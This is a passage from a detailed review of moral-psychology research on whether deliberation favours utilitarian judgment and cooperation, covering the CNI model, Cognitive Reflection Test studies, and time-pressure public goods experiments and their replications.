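If everyone read the scenarios as intended, few people should choose an option that both breaks the rule and leads to a worse outcome. In one of the 2017 experiments, people chose such options 29% of the time when the rule and the outcomes both favoured not acting, and 32% of the time when both favoured acting. Baron and Goodwin call these answers "perverse". They asked 100 people to judge five scenarios, including two from 2017, and to say which option had the better outcome and which a moral rule favoured. For the 2017 scenarios, 26%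 to 40% of answers were perverse by the researchers' classification, but only 4% to 9% were perverse by the participants' own.

This probably overstates how often people misread the scenarios. Participants classified the options after choosing between them, and Baron and Goodwin acknowledge that people may adjust such beliefs to fit their choice. Still, participants' comments showed real disagreement. For example, several people solved a scenario about a contagious student by quarantining the student.

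Gawronski and colleagues conceded that the ransom scenario was unsuitable. Changing the supposed norm had no significant effect on answers to it in six of the eight 2017 experiments, and had the wrong effect in the other two. Excluding the scenario changed the statistical significance of only one of their 24 comparisons. They rejected the broader criticism because *N* only measures whether people answer differently when an act causes harm and when it prevents harm. People can show this pattern without consciously thinking about a norm. They also reported that the model fit the data in 21 of 23 published experiments.

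In a second paper, *Consequences, norms, and inaction*, Baron and Goodwin (2021) accepted that the model usually fits well but argued that its estimates can still be wrong. They imagined a choice between a cancer test that every patient can have and a better test that only half can have. If the scenarios are so clear that nobody gives a perverse answer, and half the participants choose equal treatment while half choose to save more lives, then *C* is 0.5 and *N* is 1. The model cannot estimate *I* because nobody reaches its last step.

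Gawronski and colleagues deny that the model needs perverse answers and say that too many of them would make it fit badly. But the example shows that researchers cannot estimate all three parameters unless some people give such answers, and unclear scenarios are one likely source of them. This is a particular problem for the load experiments, since their main result concerns *I*. *I* is also the least reliable parameter, with a test-retest correlation of only 0.41, compared with more than 0.80 for *C* and *N*.

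The two sides also disagree about what a preference for inaction means. Baron and Goodwin consider it a form of deontology, because a person who follows the rule "first, do no harm" will often refuse to act. Gawronski and colleagues accept this interpretation but want to keep *I* separate from *N*, because they give different answers when a norm requires action. If Baron and Goodwin are right, the load result is compatible with Greene's model, since distracted people may be relying on a simple rule against doing harm.

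### Whether the parameters stay constant

The CNI model uses one value of *C* for all four kinds of dilemma, and one value of *N* whether the norm forbids an act or requires one. Results from the torture scenario suggest that this is too simple. In the 2017 experiment used for the table of versions above, approval of torturing a suspect fell from 66% for the kidnapper to 16% for the art thief, a difference of 49 points before rounding. Approval of stopping a partner differed by only 24 points between the same two suspects. Under the model, both differences should equal *C*. Other scenarios deviated in the opposite direction, so the average differences across scenarios were much closer (22 and 19 points), and the model can fit these averages well while describing individual scenarios badly.

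In *Invariance violations and the CNI model of moral judgments*, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested 486 people to see whether *C* and *N* stay constant across the four kinds of dilemma. When each dilemma has two possible answers, the four kinds give only four independent proportions, which is too few to estimate separate values of *C* and *N* for each kind. Letting people skip a dilemma when they were unsure raised the number to eight. Neither parameter stayed constant, and they replicated this in a second experiment. The best model had four values of *C*, two of *N*, one of *I* and one for skipping. It did better than simpler versions even after they accounted for its complexity, which matters because a model with eight parameters can easily fit eight proportions.

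*C* is likely to vary because researchers deliberately make the benefit of the sacrifice large in incongruent dilemmas and trivial in congruent ones, as Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026) explain in *Norm conflicts and morality*. Saving five lives may well capture people's attention more often than sparing someone mild discomfort.

When parameters vary, researchers can misidentify the effect of a treatment. Suppose the approval rates for acting in the four kinds of dilemma, in the order of the table of versions, are 50%, 30%, 68% and 48%, and that cognitive load lowers only the first, to 42%. The best-fitting *C* would fall from 0.20 to about 0.16, while *N* would rise from 0.23 to 0.26 and *I* from 0.52 to 0.55. People would seem to have become more sensitive to norms in general, although they changed their answers to only one kind of dilemma. In an experiment the size of those from 2017,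 the model could still pass the usual test of fit.

### Exclusive, fixed and error-free processes

Quinlan and Cohen argue that any inference from verdicts to reasoning depends on three assumptions, and that process dissociation and the CNI model still depend on them. Each answer must come from only one process in the model (exclusivity), each process must always favour the answer that researchers assigned to it in advance (prescription), and people must never make mistakes in applying a process (infallibility).

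Suppose load doesn't change Anna's moral views but makes her give the opposite of her intended answer 10% of the time. She will reject the harm in 74% of congruent dilemmas instead of 80%, and still in 50% of incongruent ones. Her *U* falls from 0.30 to 0.24 and her *D* from 0.71 to 0.66. A researcher who relies on the infallibility assumption might conclude that load had weakened her concern for outcomes when it had only made her careless. Conway and Gawronski reported no effect on *D*, but an experiment with 56 people would probably miss an effect that small.

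Random errors are a less likely explanation for the 2017 cognitive load results. In the CNI model, they would lower *N* as well as *C* and pull *I* towards 0.5. But load left *N* almost unchanged, and *I* rose past 0.5 in both experiments.

Gawronski and colleagues wrote their reply to Baron and Goodwin before Quinlan and Cohen's critique, but one of its arguments also applies to that critique. They describe the CNI model as a summary of how answers change when researchers vary outcomes and norms, one that makes no assumptions about the mental processes responsible. On this view, *C* doesn't have to represent an infallible process of weighing consequences.

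That is a reasonable defence of the model, but it limits what researchers can conclude from the model. If *C* only describes a pattern of answers, a treatment that lowers *C* may not have interfered with the weighing of outcomes. Participants may instead have read the numbers less carefully or doubted that the plan would work.

### Instrumental harm and impartial concern

Even a perfect measure of *U* or *C* would capture only part of what utilitarians believe. The philosopher Guy Kahane, the psychologist Jim Everett and their colleagues distinguish two parts of utilitarianism. One is accepting instrumental harm, which means being willing to harm an innocent person for a greater good. The other is impartial concern, which means giving everyone's well-being equal weight, including that of strangers and sometimes animals. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer connect impartial concern with utilitarians'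 support for effective altruism and animal rights.

Someone's willingness to sacrifice one person to save others can easily differ from their concern for the general good. A person who gives most of their income to strangers overseas might refuse to push the man in Footbridge, while someone who never gives to charity might push him without hesitation. Only the second would count as utilitarian in sacrificial dilemmas, though the first gives up much more for the general good. In 2018 Paul Conway and colleagues defended the dilemmas, using process dissociation to argue that approving of sacrifices does reflect concern for the greater good.

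Intuition may affect the two parts differently. In three experiments published in 2019, Valerio Capraro, Everett and Brian Earp encouraged people to rely on either intuition or deliberation. Those encouraged to use intuition were less accepting of instrumental harm, but not less impartial. These prompts can suggest to participants what the experimenter expects, and the pooled experiments on sacrificial dilemmas make a large effect on acceptance of instrumental harm unlikely. But if the difference is real, deliberating could make a person more willing to sacrifice others without making them more concerned for people in general.

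### Asking people how they decided

Cheung and colleagues take a more direct approach with their 2026 Decision Process Scale. After making a decision, people rate 12 statements about it from 0 to 100. The statements measure reliance on rules, cost-benefit reasoning, intuition and deliberation, with three statements for each. In one, people rate how important it was that the chosen action did not violate any rules. Because researchers don't have to infer reasons from choices, they can also use the scale when a rule and a cost-benefit calculation support the same action, as often happens outside the laboratory.

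Cheung and colleagues found that people's reliance on rules was independent of their reliance on cost-benefit reasoning, and that their reliance on intuition was independent of their reliance on deliberation. Someone who reports thinking hard about consequences may therefore also report giving weight to a rule. This finding supports the basic idea behind process dissociation without assuming, as that method does, which answer each process produces.

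The scale is limited because people often cannot explain their moral judgments accurately. Its wording also makes it a poor test of whether deliberation leads to cost-benefit reasoning. One of the deliberation statements is about how far people considered the consequences they anticipated, and one of the cost-benefit statements is about how far they based their choice on those consequences. People who agree with one will tend to agree with the other, so the two scores would correlate to some extent even if deliberation did not lead to cost-benefit reasoning.

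## Whether more reflective people judge differently

Researchers can also look for effects of deliberation by comparing people who are more and less inclined to reflect. If deliberation favours utilitarian responses, more reflective people should approve of more sacrifices. Several studies have found this link, but it is weak and may have little to do with deliberating about the dilemmas.

### What the Cognitive Reflection Test measures

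The most popular measure is the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT), whose original three questions Shane Frederick published in 2005. In one of them, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the test-taker has to find the price of the ball. The correct answer is five cents, which makes the bat $1.05. The tempting answer, 10 cents, would make the bat $1.10 and the total $1.20.

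Answering correctly on the Cognitive Reflection Test (CRT) takes arithmetic as well as some willingness to doubt the first number that comes to mind. Pereira (2024), in *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)*, notes that people may fail because they are bad at maths or anxious about it. Simpson (2024), in *Cognitive Reflection Drives Utilitarian Judgment in Self-Sacrificial and Other-Sacrificial Dilemmas*, reports that some researchers think the test and numerical skill correlate so strongly that psychologists should treat them as the same thing. But Simpson also cites an experiment in which cognitive load lowered CRT scores without affecting performance on equally hard maths problems that had no tempting wrong answer. The test therefore probably measures something besides numerical skill.

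A three-question test also gives a noisy score. In Simpson's first study, the test's reliability was only 0.46, where 1 means no measurement error. At that reliability, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.2.

### Whether taking the test changes verdicts

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012), in *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment*, used the CRT as a treatment, expecting its trick questions to make people more reflective. Participants rated the sacrifice in three dilemmas, including Footbridge and the crying baby, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Those who took the test first averaged 3.77, compared with 3.25 for those who took it afterwards (*d* = 0.43). The result only just reached significance, and the team had excluded 39% of the sample, leaving 92 people.

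*Estimating the reproducibility of Experimental Philosophy*, by Cova, Strickland and colleagues, reports coordinated replications of 40 studies. One team repeated this experiment with 298 people and found no significant difference (*p* = 0.24). The sample was large enough to rule out an effect as big as the original one. About 70% of the studies replicated, but only one of the four that kept the scenario the same and changed the circumstances in which people judged it.

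Two smaller replications also failed. Fereday tested about 84 people in 2019, and Pereira later tested 160. In both experiments, people who took the CRT first rated the sacrifices slightly lower, but not significantly so. Pereira used newer questions, such as how many months have 28 days, in case participants already knew the old ones, but 63% still said the questions were at least somewhat familiar. The effect was also absent among the participants who knew the questions least.

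Paxton and colleagues' second experiment was about incest between consenting adult siblings, which most people condemn and find hard to reconsider. A strong argument in defence of the siblings persuaded participants more than a weak one, but only when they had extra time to deliberate. This suggests that deliberation makes people more responsive to good arguments, which could change their verdicts in any direction. The three replications repeated only the first experiment, so they don't test this finding.

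### Reasoning and concern for outcomes

People who do well on the CRT might judge differently from people who do badly, even if taking the test doesn't change anyone's verdict. Patil, Zucchelli and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Reasoning Supports Utilitarian Resolutions to Moral Dilemmas Across Diverse Measures*, using many measures of reasoning across eight studies. They report 4,204 participants in total, but the sample sizes they list for the eight studies add up to 3,411.

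| Studies | People | Measures of reasoning | Moral measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One on a website, one in a laboratory | 1,127 and 109 | Questionnaires, logic problems, CRT | Verdicts |
| One with brain scans | 50 | Thickness of the cortex | Verdicts |
| One online | 1,029 | Questionnaires, logic problems, CRT | *U* and *D* |
| Four online | 1,096 | Learning games | *U* and *D* |

The questionnaires asked people how much they enjoy thinking, how far they rely on logic and how fairly they treat conclusions they dislike. The logic problems tested whether people could judge an argument by its form when they disbelieved its conclusion. In one of the learning games, participants chose spaceships that flew to planets where aliens gave out treasure. A player who relies on habit picks the spaceship that led to treasure last time, while a player who plans ahead realises that another spaceship bound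 for the same planet should be just as good. These strategies correspond to the model-free and model-based systems that Cushman and Crockett proposed.

In the first two studies, better reasoners did not approve of significantly more sacrifices. The Bayes factor, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the data, favoured no association by 2.45 to 1, which Patil and colleagues consider inconclusive. In the brain-scan study, people with a thicker right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex gave more utilitarian responses. But treating that thickness as a sign of deliberation requires another reverse inference, and 50 people is a small sample for studying individual differences.

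Process dissociation, which estimates concern for outcomes (*U*) separately from rejection of harm (*D*), gave a clearer result. Across the last five studies, people who reasoned better or were keener to reason had higher *U*, but reasoning had no detectable association with *D*. The link with *U* was significant for only some of the individual measures, and Patil and colleagues describe the support from the learning games as modest.

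This is evidence against the explanation that reflective people approve of sacrifices because they mind harming people less. If they did, their *D* should have been lower.

### Intelligence

If deliberation takes mental capacity, more intelligent people should be better at it. In three studies with 675 people, Bostyn, De Keersmaecker and colleagues (2019, *Bright mind, moral mind?*) tested whether intelligence is linked to utilitarian judgment. They measured intelligence in two studies by giving participants 12 minutes to solve up to 45 logic problems, and in the third with a vocabulary test. The overall correlation was almost zero (*r* = −0.02), and the Bayes factor favoured no association over a positive one by 7.2 to 1. The three studies' results differed by more than chance would usually explain, so a weak link under some conditions remains possible.

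The table compares this result with other CRT results. Bostyn and colleagues report the figures for the studies by Paxton, Cova and a team led by Aktaş.

| Study | Measure of reasoning | Moral measure | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paxton and colleagues, test first | CRT | Verdicts | 41 | 0.39 |
| Aktaş and colleagues, first study | CRT | Verdicts | 269 | 0.15 |
| Aktaş and colleagues, second study | CRT | Verdicts | 246 | 0.00 |
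| Cova and colleagues | CRT | Verdicts | 316 | 0.08 |
| Pereira, test first | CRT | Verdicts | 78 | 0.24 |
| Pereira, dilemmas first | CRT | Verdicts | 82 | 0.11 |
| Simpson, first study | CRT | *U* | 168 | 0.23 |
| Simpson, second study | CRT | *U* | 268 | 0.20 |
| Bostyn and colleagues | Intelligence | Verdicts or *U* | 675 | −0.02 |

The six correlations between CRT scores and verdicts average about 0.1 when weighted by sample size, so CRT scores predict about 1% of the variation in verdicts. The correlations with *U* are larger but still modest. In Simpson's first study, a student whose CRT score was one standard deviation above average would have a *U* about 0.04 higher than average. The process dissociation formula implies that this student would approve of sacrifices only about 2.5 percentage points more often than average.

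Bostyn and colleagues conclude that any link between deliberation and utilitarian judgment depends on people's motivation to think, not their ability. This fits poorly with the dual-process model, because Evans and Stanovich define deliberation by its use of working memory, which is a capacity. Bostyn and colleagues suggest that motivated people may simply take longer, which gives their first emotional reaction time to fade. Suter and Hertwig's results for students who spent three minutes on a distracting task would fit this explanation.

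### When the sacrifice is one's own

A utilitarian should be willing to make sacrifices as well as impose them. Simpson therefore wrote pairs of dilemmas in which the person deciding would make the sacrifice. In one, a driver can avoid hitting five people only by driving off a cliff to certain death. In the other, the driver would die to save one person older than the driver. Someone who considers only the total good should accept death in the first case but not the second, while someone who always puts others first should accept it in both. Simpson used process dissociation to estimate these two tendencies, calling them self-sacrificial utilitarianism and altruism.

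Students with higher CRT scores also scored higher on self-sacrificial utilitarianism (*r* = 0.21), and the correlation was similar in an online sample (*r* = 0.16). An earlier study by Simpson found no correlation, but it counted only how often people endorsed self-sacrifice, which mixes the two tendencies.

The reflective participants seem to have paid more attention to whether a sacrifice would do more good than harm, whoever made it. This does not mean they were more willing to give up their own lives, because the utilitarian score is the difference between how often a person endorses a sacrifice when it is worthwhile and how often they do so when it is not. Someone who endorses self-sacrifice in 60% of the worthwhile cases and 10% of the others scores 0.5, while someone who endorses it in 80% and 50% scores only 0.3. CRT scores had no correlation with altruism among the students and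 a slightly negative one in the online sample (−0.12). They were also unrelated to the students' answers on a scale of impartial concern for others (−0.05).

Simpson also told some of the online participants to rely on reason and others to rely on emotion. The reason group scored higher on both kinds of utilitarianism, but neither difference was significant (*d* was about 0.15 for both). Simpson reports that both effects appeared in a later preregistered study. Participants may have inferred from these instructions, as from others of this kind, what sort of answer the researcher expected.

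### Why reflective people might differ

Patil and colleagues acknowledge that their studies are purely correlational, so the studies don't show that further thought would change anyone's verdict. Reflective people could have formed their moral views years ago or acquired them from the people around them.

Baron, Scott and colleagues (2015), in *Why does the Cognitive Reflection Test (sometimes) predict utilitarian moral judgment*, found evidence for an explanation of this sort. They wrote new questions in the style of the CRT, some of which had no tempting wrong answer. The questions without one predicted utilitarian judgments just as well as the trick questions did. If the correlation arose because some people are good at overriding their intuitions, the trick questions should have predicted better, since they require overriding an intuition.

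Baron and colleagues instead attribute the link to actively open-minded thinking, a disposition to consider evidence against a conclusion one favours and to keep thinking before settling on an answer. People with this disposition may also have come to doubt traditional moral rules, so their first reaction to a dilemma might already differ from other people's. Similarly, in research on politics, *Reflective liberals and intuitive conservatives* found that social liberals tend to be more reflective than social conservatives, but that the relationship may be hard to change by experiment.

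Reflective people may also not hold utilitarian moral beliefs. Royzman, Landy and Leeman (2015) found in *Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* that CRT scores predicted what they call moral minimalism, roughly the view that morality demands little and leaves people free to choose. A minimalist can call the push in Footbridge acceptable without thinking anyone ought to do it, whereas a utilitarian thinks it is required. Researchers who ask only whether an act is acceptable count both people's answers as utilitarian.

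Education is another possible cause, since schooling could improve CRT scores and expose people to utilitarian arguments. It probably isn't the whole explanation, because Simpson found a correlation of 0.23 among university students with an average age of 19. They must have had similar amounts of schooling, though their courses and schools could have differed.

Some people may be more comfortable with artificial problems. Both the CRT and Footbridge require people to accept an odd premise and reason from it, as do logic problems with unbelievable conclusions. In Pereira's study, people who were more familiar with the dilemmas gave more utilitarian ratings (*r* = 0.30) and had higher CRT scores (*r* = 0.33). By a rough calculation, holding familiarity constant would cut the correlation between CRT scores and ratings by about half. But reflective people may know the dilemmas because they enjoy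 thinking about such questions, so familiarity could be a result of reflectiveness rather than a separate explanation for their ratings.

Careless answering could also produce much of the pattern. A student with the average scores from Simpson's first study might, for example, start giving the opposite of the intended answer 10% of the time.

| Score | Without slips | With 10% slips | Correlation with CRT |
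|---|---|---|---|
| *U* (sacrificing others) | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| *D* | 0.57 | 0.55 | −0.02 |
| Self-sacrificial utilitarianism | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Altruism | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.01 |

Careless mistakes lower the two utilitarian scores, which are the ones that correlate with the CRT, and barely affect the others. If careless people also fall for the CRT's trick questions, these correlations could arise without any difference in moral outlook. Simpson excluded students who failed several comprehension checks, which would reduce this problem but not remove it. However, careless people should also do badly on intelligence tests, and Bostyn and colleagues found no overall link between those tests and moral judgment, although only one of their three studies used process dissociation.

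Researchers could distinguish between some of these explanations by adding the CRT to a two-response experiment. If reflective people become more utilitarian by deliberating about the dilemma, CRT scores should predict second answers better than first answers. If they already hold different moral beliefs, the scores should predict both answers about equally well.

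## Deliberation, cooperation and honesty

In economic games, participants' choices determine how much real money they and others take home, so self-sacrifice means giving up money. In Simpson's dilemmas, people could endorse self-sacrifice without giving anything up. Researchers have combined economic games with treatments used in dilemma experiments, mostly deadlines and delays, to test whether deliberation makes people more generous or more honest.

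### The public goods game

Much of the research on cooperation uses the public goods game. In *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017), four strangers each received $4 and privately decided how much of it to put into a common project. The experimenters doubled the money in the project and split it equally among the four, whatever each had contributed. The game was anonymous and lasted one round, so nobody could build a reputation or punish anyone for keeping money back. Each player earned:

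payoff = 4 − own contribution + (2 × total contributions)/4

A player who contributes a dollar gets 50 cents back, and each of the other three also gets 50 cents. The table shows the payoffs when every player contributes either everything or nothing.

| Players who contribute $4 | Each contributor earns | Each player who keeps $4 earns | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8 | – | $32 |
| 3 | $6 | $10 | $28 |
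| 2 | $4 | $8 | $24 |
| 1 | $2 | $6 | $20 |
| 0 | – | $4 | $16 |

Whatever the others do, a player earns $2 more by keeping the $4 than by contributing it, but the group earns $4 less. Someone who cared equally about all four players would contribute everything. If deliberation made people more concerned with the greater good in general, it should raise contributions.

### Why deliberation might make people selfish

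The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues, including Greene, predicted the opposite. According to their social heuristics hypothesis, people's intuitions favour behaviour that usually benefits them in daily life. Evans and Rand (2019) explain that cooperation is usually beneficial because it gives people a good reputation and institutions penalise those who cheat. When people deliberate, they adapt their behaviour to the current situation. In a single anonymous game, a player earns the most by contributing nothing, so people who deliberate should contribute less.

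The hypothesis predicts that people whose daily lives have rewarded selfishness will have selfish intuitions and will stay selfish when they deliberate. It also predicts that deliberation won't reduce cooperation when cooperating can benefit the player, for instance because the players will meet again.

This prediction is compatible with Greene's original model of moral dilemmas. Under both theories, people deliberate by working out the consequences of each option. A bystander in Footbridge has no money at stake and compares one death with five, while a player in the public goods game may compare earning $8 with earning $10. If both theories are right, deliberation has no general tendency to serve the greater good, because its effect depends on whose outcomes people consider.

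A rival theory, the self-control account, holds that people's first impulses are selfish and that they need deliberation to restrain them. It predicts that a deadline will reduce contributions.

### The studies of 2012

*Spontaneous giving and calculated greed* (Rand, Greene and Nowak, 2012) reported ten studies with three kinds of evidence. First, people who decided faster contributed more. That result alone is weak evidence about intuition, since people also decide quickly when they have a clear preference. The team therefore ran two experiments in which some participants had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait at least 10 seconds. Hurried participants gave more, whether they had 40 cents or $4 to divide (Discover, *Quick lend me some money humans act more generously under time pressure*).

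In another experiment, the team used a prime, a task meant to put people in a certain frame of mind. Before the game, participants recalled a time when either intuition or careful reasoning had served them well. Those primed to trust their intuition contributed more than those primed to reflect.

The time-pressure results depended on which participants the team counted. In the $4 experiment, with college students, hurried participants gave 15.3 percentage points more of their money than those who had to wait. But this comparison left out everyone who broke the time limit, and about half of the hurried participants in the 2012 experiments had answered too late. With everyone included, the students gave 49.4% under time pressure and 40.8% after a delay, a difference of 8.6 points that was not significant (interval −1.8 to 19.0). The 40-cent experiment also showed no significant difference with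 everyone included, but the team later combined the two experiments and found a significant difference.

### Twenty-one laboratories

Bouwmeester and colleagues organised a replication of the student experiment in 21 laboratories across 12 countries, with 3,596 participants. Rand supplied the original materials and advised on the procedure. Each laboratory registered its plans in advance, and the main analysis included people who had broken the time limits. The table shows the contributions of hurried participants minus those of participants who had to wait, in percentage points.

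| Participants in the analysis | Number in the replication | Original study | Replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 3,596 | 8.6 | −0.4 |
| Only those who kept to the time limit | 2,276 | 15.3 | 10.4 |
| Only those who understood the game | 2,304 | – | −0.6 |
| Only those new to such studies | 2,000 | – | −2.2 |
| Only those who met all three conditions | 792 | – | 12.3 |

The interval for the main result runs from −2.6 to 1.9, and results differed between laboratories no more than chance would explain. An effect appears only in the two rows that exclude people who broke the time limit.

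As in the dilemma experiments, excluding participants who did not follow the timing instructions can create a false effect, because the two groups lose very different people. Only 34% of the hurried participants answered in time, while 93% of those told to wait did so. Suppose that 34 of every 100 people decide quickly and contribute 70% of their money, while the other 66 take longer and contribute 54%, whether or not anyone hurries them. The average contribution is then about 59% in both groups. If the researcher drops everyone who missed the deadline, only the quick deciders remain in the time-pressure group, and its average rises to 70%. The other group's average hardly changes, because quick deciders can wait when asked. The researcher then finds a difference of nearly 11 points, about as large as the one in the replication, even though the deadline changed nobody's contribution.

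Defenders of the hypothesis reply that including everyone hides a real effect, because a person who took 20 seconds despite the deadline may have deliberated as much as someone told to wait. This is a fair point, and we can estimate how much it matters. The share of people who decided within 10 seconds was about 27 points higher in the time-pressure group than in the delay group (34.1% vs. 7.5%). If the instructions affected contributions only by making people decide within that time, the effect on the people they hurried would be the overall difference divided by 0.27, or −1.4 points, with an interval from about −10 to 7. So the replication doesn't rule out a modest effect among these people, but it makes an effect of 10 or 15 points unlikely.

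The instructions also changed the speed of many people who missed the deadline. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group took between 11 and 16 seconds on average, and the group told to wait took between 22 and 34. Bouwmeester and colleagues point out that for the 10-point difference to be real, the instructions must have had the opposite effect on people who missed the deadline. Those people might have deliberated even more than the people who had to wait, but that seems far-fetched.

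### Two meta-analyses

*Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (Rand, 2016), a meta-analysis published a year before the replication, pooled 67 studies of cooperation games with 17,647 participants. The studies used various treatments to promote intuition or deliberation. In games where cooperating could not benefit them, people contributed 17.3% more under the intuitive conditions. In games where it could, the treatments made no significant difference. Both results match the social heuristics hypothesis. Three tests showed no sign of publication bias.

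The 17.3% is a relative increase. In absolute terms, the increase was about six percentage points, or about four when the analysis included people who hadn't complied with the treatment. For the time-pressure studies alone, Bouwmeester and colleagues report an increase of 4.3 points without those people and 1.3 points with them.

Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, repeated the analysis with 82 experiments and 29,315 participants, including the 21 replications. They counted all participants, including those who had not complied. Intuition increased cooperation by 2.2 points, a statistically significant effect (*p* = 0.005). But the results varied more between experiments than chance would explain, so the team compared the treatments. The estimates below follow from their regression.

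| Treatment | Extra cooperation under intuition |
|---|---|
| Time pressure | 0.6 points |
| Depletion | 0.4 points |
| Cognitive load | 1.3 points |
| Recalling a time when intuition paid off | 1.8 points |
| Other prompts, such as an instruction to use intuition | 3.2 points |
| Instruction to rely on emotion over reason | 15.5 points |

The last row comes from six experiments. Without them, the average effect fell to 1.0 point and was no longer significant (*p* = 0.076), and most of the disagreement between experiments disappeared. If the true effect is one point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

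Kvarven and colleagues doubt that the six experiments measured intuition at all. Participants told to use their heart may take this as a request to be nice, and those told to use their brain may take it as a warning not to be gullible. A deadline gives no such hint about which choice the researchers want. Appeals to emotion may instead be the only treatment that works, but the social heuristics hypothesis concerns intuition in general and gave no reason to expect this.

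The effect of the emotional instructions seems to be real. PsyPost's *Asking people to use your heart rather than your brain* reports a later Swedish experiment in which such instructions made people more generous across a series of games, including one where they could give money to charity. The result fits equally well with emotion making people kinder and with participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted, and neither explanation would show that deliberation makes people selfish.

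Rand replied to an early version of the analysis that many experiments had shown no effect because participants had missed the deadlines or misunderstood the game. Kvarven and colleagues found no clear relationship between an experiment's compliance rate and the size of its effect. When they excluded everyone who hadn't complied, they found a significant effect even without the emotional instructions, as in the replication. They don't trust that result, because their reanalysis of one earlier dataset showed that people who comply differ from those who don't.

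### A deadline that people meet

The best way to address the dispute over exclusions is to run an experiment in which few people miss the deadline. Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) did this in *Is intuition really cooperative?* with 935 people in the UK. They let participants practise with the on-screen slider before the game and warned them that they would earn nothing from it if they answered late. Compliance rose to 90% under time pressure, close to the 93% among those who had to wait, so excluding the rest made little difference to the results.

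Participants read one of three sets of instructions. With short instructions like those of 2012, hurried participants contributed 7.4 points more (interval −0.2 to 15.1). The interval just includes zero, but the team's rank-based test gave a significant result (*p* = 0.025). With long, analytical instructions there was no difference (−0.5 points), and with an interactive calculator the difference was 4.8 points and not significant. Isler and colleagues had expected this pattern because they thought long instructions would make everyone reflect.

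They described the result as the first independent evidence from time pressure for intuitive cooperation, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the effects under short and long instructions did not differ significantly (*p* ≈ 0.15). Averaging all three versions gives an effect of about 3.9 points, with an interval from roughly −0.4 to 8.3. As in many dilemma experiments, participants could also have begun deliberating before the clock started.

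Many participants also misunderstood the payoffs. Only 43% of people with the short instructions knew both that they would earn the most by keeping everything and that the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything. The long instructions lowered this to 32%. A person who wrongly believes that contributing will earn them the most may contribute out of self-interest, and the researcher will record it as cooperation.

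Studies disagree about how time pressure affects people who understand the game. In the short-instruction group, Isler and colleagues found that time pressure significantly increased contributions only among people who understood the game. In another public goods experiment, Goeschl and Lohse found that it reduced contributions among people who clearly understood the game. In the 21 laboratories, time pressure made no difference to people who understood the game.

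Isler and Maule's later work did not support the idea that people cooperate intuitively. In *Religion, Parochialism and Intuitive Cooperation* (Isler, Yilmaz and Maule, 2021), 1,280 practising Christians played a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which the experimenters double any money a player gives to the other. Some had to decide within 10 seconds and others had to wait 20. The team had preregistered a prediction that hurried people would give more, but the results did not support this. In unplanned analyses, people gave 6.4% more after the delay than under time pressure, and the difference was 12.6% among those who understood the game. When the team added 1,280 atheists to the sample, people still gave 4.2% more after the delay.

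These results fit the self-control account, but they are exploratory, and Isler and colleagues say they need confirmation. In 2018, the same team had found the clearest support for intuitive cooperation. With a similar method and a larger sample, they now found a small effect in the other direction. The difference could be due to two small true effects or to chance.

A third paper, *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions* (Isler, Gächter and colleagues, 2021), compared providing a public good, by contributing one's own money, with maintaining an existing one, by not taking money out of it. Maule reports in a summary for his university, *Explaining the thinking underpinning human cooperation*, that people were intuitively selfish when maintaining a public good and became more cooperative as they deliberated. When people were providing one,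 there was limited support for the social heuristics hypothesis. But the main influence on cooperation was reciprocity, the wish to match what people expected others to do. Someone who expects the other three players to contribute may do the same, however long they deliberate.

### Whether some people are intuitively generous

Deliberation may make intuitively kind people more selfish and intuitively selfish people kinder, which could produce an average effect near zero. Opposite effects could also cancel out in the dilemma experiments.

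*When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) looked for such a difference among 652 people at an Italian laboratory. Each person chose between three ways of dividing 96 points among four people. The most selfish option gave the chooser 30 points and the others an average of 22, while the most generous gave the chooser 24 and the others an average of 24. The team scored choices from 1 to 3, with 3 the most generous. Participants also completed a questionnaire about perspective taking, the tendency to see things from other people's point of view.

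Response times were available for 525 participants. Among those high in perspective taking (one standard deviation above average), slower people made slightly less generous choices, scoring 0.04 lower for each extra 10 seconds. Among those low in perspective taking, slower people were slightly more generous, but not significantly so. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues suggest that people who readily imagine how others will fare think of others first and their own loss later, while other people do the reverse.

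The evidence for this explanation is thin. The team did not manipulate how long participants thought, and a slow choice may have been a difficult one. The most generous option cost the chooser only €0.18. The team had preregistered an analysis that used the Cognitive Reflection Test instead of response time, which showed no such pattern, and added the response-time analysis later. The questionnaire also measured the tendency to feel sympathy for others, which had the opposite relationship with response time. When the team put both traits into one model, neither interaction was significant, although the two differed from each other.

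A larger experiment suggests caution about all such differences between people. In *Estimating Heterogeneity in Intuitive Prosociality*, Kvarven, Strømland and Torsvik (2025) had 1,390 people, chosen to represent the Norwegian population, play the dictator game, in which one person decides how much of a sum to give to another, who has no say. Some participants had to decide under time pressure. The *Journal of Economic Psychology* published the study in 2026 as *Intuitive Prosociality*, the title of an earlier draft (Strømland and Torsvik, 2019).

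That draft reports that time pressure had no overall effect on giving among people new to the game. Rand and others had suggested that experienced participants stop trusting their generous intuitions, so the team gave only some people practice, but practice did not change the effect of time pressure. They then estimated the effect separately in many subgroups that earlier researchers had thought important. If time pressure affects nobody, about 5% of such tests should still reach significance by chance, and roughly that proportion did. Kvarven and colleagues conclude that the apparent link between intuition and generosity is probably due to false positives.

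Their conclusion applies most directly to time pressure and to giving money away. They can't exclude a difference in a trait they didn't measure, or one too small to detect with 1,390 people. But anyone who proposes a new trait needs to test it in a preregistered experiment that changes how long people think.

### Lying for money

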